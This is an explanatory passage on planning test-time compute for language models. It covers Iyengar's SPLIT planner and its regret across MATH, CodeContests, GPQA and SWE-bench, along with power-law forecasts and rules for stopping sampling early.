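The best choices differ so much between tasks that Iyengar proposes running a pilot before choosing. His planner, SPLIT, typically collects 32 answers to each of a set of tasks, along with correct labels and the verifier's verdicts. From these it estimates how solve rates vary across tasks, how strongly the models' failures correlate, and how often the verifier errs. It then calculates the expected accuracy of every combination of models, samples, checks and thresholds that fits the budget, and picks the best.

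Iyengar tested it by running the pilot on half of the tasks and applying the plan to the other half. Regret here is how many percentage points a plan falls short of the best one in hindsight, averaged over several budgets.

| Setting | Planner | Best fixed rule | Worst fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | 11.95 | 19.81 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 0.62 | 0.94 | 3.74 |
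| MATH-500, judges | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.69 |
| GPQA, judges | 0.02 | 1.20 | 3.84 |
| SWE-bench Verified, thresholds | 0.33 | 2.62 | 3.58 |

The large losses in the first row come mostly from small budgets. One answer from the 70-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as about eight from the 8-billion-parameter one, so a rule that always uses the strongest model sometimes can't generate even one answer within the budget. With a budget of four small-model answers, the planner sampled three and reached 36 percent. A sensible operator would switch to the smaller model without a planner, so the other rows are a better guide to the planner's value.

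The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because an error that affects all plans equally doesn't change their order. On CodeContests, its largest forecasting error averaged 3.2 to 8.5 points depending on the budget, but its regret was only 0.2 to 1.2 points.

Errors matter when they affect some plans more than others. On GPQA, judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty. Using one average rate for all questions, the planner predicted a 10-point gain from nine calls at n = 64, but the actual gain was 4.8 points. It predicted 4.6 points when it used each pilot question's own rates. On SWE-bench Verified, the version with average rates had a regret of 2.36 points, hardly better than a fixed threshold. The 0.33 in the table comes from a version that lets the verifier's accuracy vary by issue. A version that chose between the two automatically had a regret of 0.56.

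### Where simpler methods do better

On CodeContests, always using the strongest model was not significantly worse than using the planner. It beats the planner by about half a point if all models have the same price per token, or if the price rises only with the square root of model size. The rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues also matched the planner on MATH-500.

A simple power-law curve fitted to the pilot results sometimes forecasts accuracy beyond the pilot better than the planner's formula does. For highest-score selection on SWE-bench Verified, the power law had an average error of 1.6 points, against 3.3 for the formula. For coverage on MATH and CodeContests, the errors were 2.6 points for the power law and 3.3 for the formula. The formula did better when accuracy leveled off because the verifier accepted wrong answers, since a power law keeps predicting growth. With a simulated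 verifier and up to 8,192 samples, the formula's error was 1.9 points and the power law's was 7.6.

A pilot also has to use the same models as the full run. When Iyengar calibrated on a few of the oldest SWE-bench systems, every method badly underestimated later ones. The regret figures also exclude the pilot's compute and labelling, so planning makes most sense for a large batch of similar tasks.

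### Stopping at the first acceptance

The first accepted answer is as likely to be correct as one picked from many. On CodeContests, stopping at the first accepted answer used 5 to 25 percent less of the budget, with the largest saving at the largest budget, and kept accuracy within 0.25 points of the original plan's. Using the saved budget on unresolved tasks, and updating the choice of model after each rejection, raised accuracy by 0.56 points on average. Most of that gain came from reallocating the budget.

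The extra attempts go to harder tasks, and Iyengar's measure doesn't penalize the additional wrong answers that result. If wrong answers do harm, it may be better to leave the savings unspent. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) gives another reason to avoid the hardest tasks. In every workload it examined, wrong answers were longer than correct ones, and tasks with lower solve rates produced longer outputs, so each failed attempt also takes more compute.

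Highest-score selection has no first acceptance to stop at. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* instead fits two normal distributions to the scores seen so far and assumes that the one with the higher average belongs to correct answers. If the other distribution is wider, its highest scores eventually overtake those of correct answers, at roughly

n = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

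Sampling stops at that point, but never before 32 draws. With one reward model, accuracy often declined at large n. The rule improved accuracy on the datasets where this happened and reduced the number of samples.

The estimate is very sensitive to the standard deviations, though. If the averages differ by 2, the formula gives an n of about 7 for standard deviations of 1 and 2, but about 3,000 for 1 and 1.5. The rule also fails if wrong answers have the higher average score, which only labelled answers can reveal.
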